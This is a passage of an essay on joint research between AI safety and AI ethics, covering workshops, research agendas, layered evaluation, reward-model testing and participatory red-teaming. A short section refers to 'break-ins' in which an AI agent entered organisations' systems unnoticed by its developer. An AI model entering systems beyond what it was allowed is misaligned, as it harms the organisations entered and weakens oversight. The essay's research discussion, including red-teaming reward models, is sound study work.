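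Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, wants to bring such people in because those most affected will fight hardest. He also argues that AI safety can match the industry's money and influence only by allying with groups that already have power. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He fears that a popular movement would take up everyone's concerns and stop working on extinction risk, and that the demands that draw crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, often make poor policy. He would rather rely on the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

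There is little evidence to settle this. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, argues that the field seldom acts without proof that something will work. No earlier effort to make the field more diverse has succeeded well enough to provide that proof. A poll that Transformer cites gives McCoy some support, because every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. A movement that talks about little except existential risk will therefore struggle to grow.

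The column in The Progressive is a small test of Leicht's fear. It calls for a moratorium, but only on capacity for the largest models, and for developers to show that they can control their systems before deploying them. In this case, concern about electricity bills did not displace concern about loss of control. But legislators have to bargain over demands that a column can simply list, so Leicht could still be right about what would survive in a law.

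### Present harms and future risks

The break-ins weaken the division between present harms and future risks. People usually class loss of control as a future risk, but identifiable organisations have now lost time and money to a limited form of it. Anyone who dismissed the subject as science fiction has to account for that. Safety researchers also have an example of a developer that failed to notice what its own agent had done, and then failed to report it.

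The inequality between affected groups in how quickly they get a response is harder to remove. Services Australia has a security team, and Australia's prime minister could complain to Altman directly. The government published the terms of its review two weeks after OpenAI's email and accepted the recommendations less than seven weeks later, although no personal records are known to have been exposed. The data labellers in Kenya and people wrongly refused benefits in the EU have had no response this quick.

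The contrast suggests that a harm gets a quicker response when it reaches an institution with the power to respond, though it does not prove the distraction argument, because the governments are different. Australia's reporting law could extend some of that protection to individuals. HeadTopics reports that the government wants companies to inform "affected parties" within a fixed time. If that phrase covers only the organisation that an agent enters, patients whose records the agent opens will still depend on that organisation to warn them.

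## Proposals for joint research

Some safety and ethics researchers had tried to combine their work well before the break-ins of 2026. They proposed new ways to test models, rules about whom to consult, and problems that the two fields could study together.

### The Stanford workshop

On 16 and 17 November 2023, safety researchers attended a workshop at Stanford University with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Two Stanford centres hosted it with a laboratory at Seth Lazar's university in Australia. According to Stanford HAI, employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke alongside academics.

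There was disagreement about who should take part in safety decisions. Marie-Therese Png, of Oxford, said that AI developers extract cheap labour from poorer countries, and that people there should help decide what counts as a risk. She thought some communities might need a say in a technology before they had access to it. But it was unclear who could speak for populations with little power, and long consultation can delay justice.

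They also disagreed about what a model should align with. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, objected that alignment research wrongly assumes a single set of human needs. Mark Riedl, of Georgia Tech, suggested that a model should follow the norms of the group using it, which it could learn from stories. The audience asked which part of the group would set those norms. Riedl had no technical way to ensure that the norms served minorities.

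A third dispute was about mathematics. Tegan Maharaj, of the University of Toronto, used simulations to compare methods of tracing Covid contacts, and said that such modelling often reveals harms that build up for marginalised groups. Some participants worried that researchers put numbers on a concept before they understand it. They mentioned intersectionality, the idea that Black women, for example, may face discrimination that neither Black men nor white women face. A model that simply added an effect of race to an effect of sex would miss that discrimination.

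Many participants agreed that human feedback comes too late in a model's development to do all that people expect of it. They also wanted test results to have consequences. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face thought that whether they did depended on the subject, and that a finding about terrorism would probably have more effect than most.

The workshop's report, published in July 2024, ends with a call to widen the coalition, but it names no joint project or budget. Participants complained that safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, but every speaker in the report came from a university, research institute or company.

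### Fifteen proposals from Curtis and colleagues

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan. Its 14 authors include the established safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, and Kirk-Giannini, the philosopher who argued for a broad definition of safety. Most of the discussions behind it took place at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, though the researchers also thank people they met at FAccT and Stanford. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger says that ethics researchers have expertise relevant to governance, and that as far as he can tell nobody in AI safety understands their field very well.

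Seven of the 15 proposals concern governance, including liability law, support for whistleblowers and experiments in public deliberation. Five concern understanding AI systems, for example through interpretability and the study of accidents. The other three concern effects on society, such as manipulation and political polarisation.

One proposal is to require feedback from a wide range of people before a company deploys a powerful system. Curtis and colleagues argue that people whose lives a technology will shape should have a say in it, and that they are more likely to know how it will affect them. For example, a blind claimant testing an agency's planned chatbot for benefit claims might find that it closes the conversation before her screen reader has finished, a problem a sighted engineer could easily miss.

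Curtis and colleagues expect that few companies would do this without a legal requirement, and they want research into which process works best. They don't say who would choose the participants or what a company would have to do about an objection. If the law only required consultation, the agency could note the blind claimant's complaint and launch the chatbot anyway.

Another proposal is to test the reward models used in preference training. Developers usually check how well a reward model predicts human judgements held out of its training. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such judgements involve African American English. If the model gets half of those 50 right and 90 per cent of the rest, its overall score is 88 per cent, which is high enough to hide the failure on African American English.

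Curtis and colleagues want developers to test whether reward models reward the qualities they are supposed to, such as honesty, and to check that rewording a text without changing its meaning leaves its score the same. They also want testers to look for odd strings of text that distort the score. Searching for these strings is simpler than attacking a chatbot, because a reward model produces a number instead of a conversation. But companies keep most reward models private, so outsiders can't attack them as they can a public chatbot. Companies may also reuse these reward models to train other models.

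Curtis and colleagues also ask which preferences a reward model should count. For example, some raters may give a low score to a helpful answer to a woman who wants to travel alone, because they think women shouldn't. Counting that preference would restrict someone else's choices. Curtis and colleagues accept that leaving such preferences out may lower a model's performance in the short term.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues ran dialect tests of reward models that are close to this proposal, though it may not have influenced them. The agenda has had a modest readership, with 287 downloads by June 2026 from SSRN, an online library of research papers. This count excludes copies obtained elsewhere.

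Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are organised. That is reasonable in a research agenda. But if technical remedies often fail because of institutions, they may have dropped some of the most useful ideas from those discussions.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to test models based on the principle in system safety that context determines whether a capability causes harm. All 13 researchers worked at Google DeepMind. They divided evaluation into three layers, which researchers can work on at the same time. The first is the model's capability, the second is what happens when people use it, and the third is its effect on society, the economy and the environment.

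For example, parents might ask a chatbot, in a language with little text online, how much fever medicine to give a child. The table shows what each layer would add in this case.

| Layer | Question | Who is best placed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the chatbot recommend an unsafe dose? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | How often does a parent measure out an unsafe dose? | The company that builds the health service |
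| Systemic impact | Do fewer children come to harm once the service is widespread? | Governments and other outside bodies |

For the first layer, doctors who speak the language could write several hundred questions and check the model's answers. Suppose 8 per cent of the answers are unsafe, compared with 1 per cent in English. The developer would then know that the model is worse in this language, but not what parents will do with the answers.

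For the second layer, researchers could watch parents read an answer and fill a syringe with water. Out of 1,000 parents, 80 would get an unsafe answer. If a quarter of them noticed, 60 would still measure a wrong dose. If 5 per cent of the other 920 misread a safe answer, another 46 would measure a wrong dose. The total would be 106 wrong doses, whereas the developer would have expected 80 from the first test.

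Whether 106 wrong doses in every 1,000 is good or bad depends on what parents did before. If they had been guessing, and got 200 in every 1,000 wrong, the chatbot would nearly halve the errors. But if the health ministry closed a nurses' telephone line because the chatbot was available, and callers to that line had got only 30 in every 1,000 wrong, errors among those parents would more than triple, even though the model's test scores had not changed. A ministry could measure the effect by introducing the chatbot in a few districts first and comparing overdoses there with overdoses elsewhere. An outside body should probably do the comparison, because the ministry would be judging its own decision.

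The layers also cover some of the harms of production. Weidinger and colleagues put harm to data annotators in the second layer, where researchers could study it through surveys and interviews, and the effects of data centres on local communities in the third. Their framework would therefore give a researcher reason to study both annotators in Nairobi and communities near data centres in Memphis.

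They collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* reports that 85.6 per cent of these tested capability, the first layer, while 5.3 per cent tested human interaction and 9.1 per cent systemic impact. Coverage was uneven even within popular subjects. Of the 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17 per cent dealt with stereotypes linking men and women to occupations, while few covered religion, age, disability or social class.

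### Later work on the second and third layers

Several of the same researchers published a version of the survey at AIES, the ethics conference, as *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). Other researchers have also taken up the framework. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label text, presents the three layers as an established approach. These papers are signs that researchers find the framework useful, but neither tests how people use a model.

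Such tests still seem uncommon. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that few evaluations follow a conversation over many turns, and that most multi-turn evaluations assume a malicious user. Silva likewise found very few safety papers that study people. OpenAI's published tests of replies to users in crisis belong mainly to the first layer, because they score what the model writes.

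The Neely Center at the University of Southern California tries to measure people's experiences with a survey, which Curtis and colleagues want to extend to more countries. About 10 per cent of Americans said in spring 2023 that they had used a language model, and 18 per cent said so that autumn. Few used one for companionship or mental health, and few reported harm.

But a general survey can easily miss rare harms. A sample of 2,000 people at that time would have included about 360 users. At the weekly rate of suicidal conversations that OpenAI later estimated, probably none of them would have been at risk. The survey would also miss people whose benefits an agency had stopped because of a model they had never heard of.

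Affected people could take part in red-teaming. According to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), in most exercises organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour (usually by writing prompts), and analyse the results. The paper argues that red teams should also examine the organisation that builds the model and the society that will use it.

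An organiser could recruit the group in the first step from people the system will affect. Benefit claimants know which questions officials ask and which honest answers get people into trouble, so they could write realistic prompts that a security specialist would not think of. They could also point out that an official has no time to check the model's advice. But if the organiser only lets them write prompts, the company will hear about faulty answers and not about the overworked official. Google DeepMind's focus groups with marginalised Americans had a similar limit, because participants discussed conversations the researchers had picked.

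### Five subjects for the two fields

The most recent of these proposals comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. After sorting papers by how far they engaged with the other field, they had a language model record which risks and remedies the 163 most engaged papers discussed, and whether each paper endorsed, qualified or contested them. Only 1.4 per cent of these judgements contested anything, while 71 per cent were endorsements. From the results they drew five opportunities:

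1. Agree on what an evaluation can prove. About three-quarters of the papers from each field discuss this.
2. Study how safeguards interfere with one another.
3. Combine research on the misuse of openly available models with research on who controls AI and who can afford it.
4. Study the safety of many AI systems acting together. Only six papers did so.
5. Work on public oversight and on competition between developers. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields discuss oversight, but only one of the 21 such ethics papers does.

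Nobody checked the language model's coding in this part of the study against an independent judgement, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate. This part also covered only the few papers that already dealt with the other field, and people who had never thought about that field might disagree much more.

The second opportunity has the clearest practical use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that methods that make a language model less toxic can bias it against marginalised groups, so a safety measure can worsen a harm that ethics researchers study. Their second example is a mathematical result showing that it is harder to make learning both robust and private than to achieve either alone, so protecting the people in the training data may weaken safety by making a model easier to attack.

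A hypothetical example shows what a joint study would measure. A platform receives 10,000 posts, a tenth of them in African American English, and 2 per cent of the posts in each dialect are abusive. The platform can set its abuse filter to lenient or strict.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts caught, out of 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Harmless posts in standard English removed, out of 8,820 | 88 | 265 |
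| Harmless posts in African American English removed, out of 980 | 20 | 78 |

A safety team that looked only at the first row would choose the strict setting, which would catch 60 more abusive posts but wrongly remove 235 more harmless ones. Speakers of African American English would have written about a quarter of those harmless posts, although they write only a tenth of all posts. An ethics team that looked only at wrong removals would choose the lenient setting, which would leave up 60 more abusive posts, some of which might be aimed at those same speakers.

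After comparing all three rows, the teams could look for a better option. Under the strict setting, the filter would flag 96 posts in the dialect, and reviewers who speak it could restore the 78 harmless ones. But they would also have to read the 18 abusive posts, which would shift some of the harm to them, as happened at Sama. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want studies of this kind to establish who bears the harm. Even with these numbers, somebody would still have to decide how many wrong removals are acceptable for each abusive post caught.

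### Advice too general to use

Engineers are right that ethics advice can be hard to implement, because an instruction to respect the dignity of marginalised users gives them nothing to measure. *Risk of What* similarly argues, from safety engineering, that if safety assessments had to cover harm to whole social systems, engineers would have to guard against more bad outcomes than their methods for identifying and analysing risks can handle. It proposes adding only psychological harm to the physical harm that assessments already cover. That would include a teenager in distress and probably the labellers in Nairobi, but a wrongly refused benefit would count only for the distress it caused.

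The complaint that advice from ethics is vague applies to safety research too. "Align the model with human values" is no easier to implement, but safety researchers kept that aim and developed methods for pursuing it, such as preference training. Advice from ethics can be made precise in the same way. For example, an engineer can follow the instruction "Report the rate of wrong removals for each dialect."

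Part of a community's concern is usually lost when it is turned into a measure, as participants at Stanford feared. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test of harmful stereotypes that included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". A team could improve its score on that test without making anybody better off. Ethics researchers may sometimes keep their advice general to avoid this, but an engineer with a deadline still needs something to test. Ethics researchers and engineers would do better to choose the measure together and write down what it misses.

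### Borrowed language and unpaid time

Critics of joint work worry that safety researchers and companies will adopt their vocabulary but keep control of decisions. Some proponents share this concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one field can invoke the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its methods or priorities. Curtis and colleagues warn of "democracy washing" and want public deliberation to have real power over how AI is governed. They suggest that some groups might get a veto.

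One test for this is whether the people consulted could have changed the outcome. In the benefits example, the claimants would need the power to delay the launch until the agency fixed the fault, or to take their objection to somebody with that power. A record of how often consultation has delayed or changed a product would be better evidence than a count of meetings.

Taking part also takes up people's time. Weidinger and colleagues accept that this burden can make an evaluation undesirable for the community it is meant to help, and that being studied can amount to surveillance. The 44 participants in DeepMind's focus groups spent a total of 66 hours in discussion alone. At $50 an hour, that time would cost $3,300, which a large developer could easily pay.

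For an advocacy group with two employees, staff time is a bigger problem than money. If ten companies and agencies each asked it for three days of help a year, it would lose 30 working days from its own priorities. Payment would help, but a group that came to depend on a developer's fees might find it harder to criticise the developer. A public fund that paid for participation would reduce that dependence. Companies could also share the results of one consultation instead of each running their own.

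### Critch's argument from inside the safety field

Critch gives safety researchers a reason for joint work even if they do not share the critics' priorities. He warns that the value of technical work depends on how others apply it, and gives three examples. An obedient model will help a user who wants to build a dangerous AI system, and a truthful model will answer that user's questions accurately. Interpretability helps developers understand their models, which speeds up their work and may intensify a race between companies. He adds that when researchers get better at making AI do what people want, companies quickly use the improvement to release products faster.

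This shows that safety research can be misused, but not that it usually does more harm than good. A researcher may reasonably expect a model that respects refusals to be better than one that ignores them, even if they can't predict everything its users will do.

Critch's argument is more persuasive as advice about what to find out. Critch wants technical staff to work out explicitly how others will apply their ideas. Someone who builds a better classifier for hateful text might ask who else would want it, since a government could retrain it to find criticism of its leaders. Most machine-learning researchers aren't trained to answer that sort of question, so a safety researcher who accepts Critch's argument has good reason to work with people who are, such as those who study how police forces, employers and welfare offices use software.

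### Posts, money and conferences

Joint work has some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new professional body, as an attempt to build a community with expertise in both subjects, but they describe no research or policy that has come from it. At FAccT in 2024, Andrew Smart and colleagues led a session that drew on system safety engineering and studies of labour, according to Stone in *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*. The notice records what they hoped to discuss but no result.

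SSRN lists Samuel Curtis, who co-wrote the research agenda, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's renamed AI safety institute. His affiliation does not show that the centre has adopted any of the 15 proposals.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for part of Kasirzadeh's work through its AI2050 programme. She and Gyevnár suggest that larger commitments might include joint doctoral programmes, red-teaming groups drawn from both fields and shared standards for peer review, but they do not say which would work best. They also ask whether some sources of funding encourage researchers to attack the other field instead of working with it, but their study did not cover funding.
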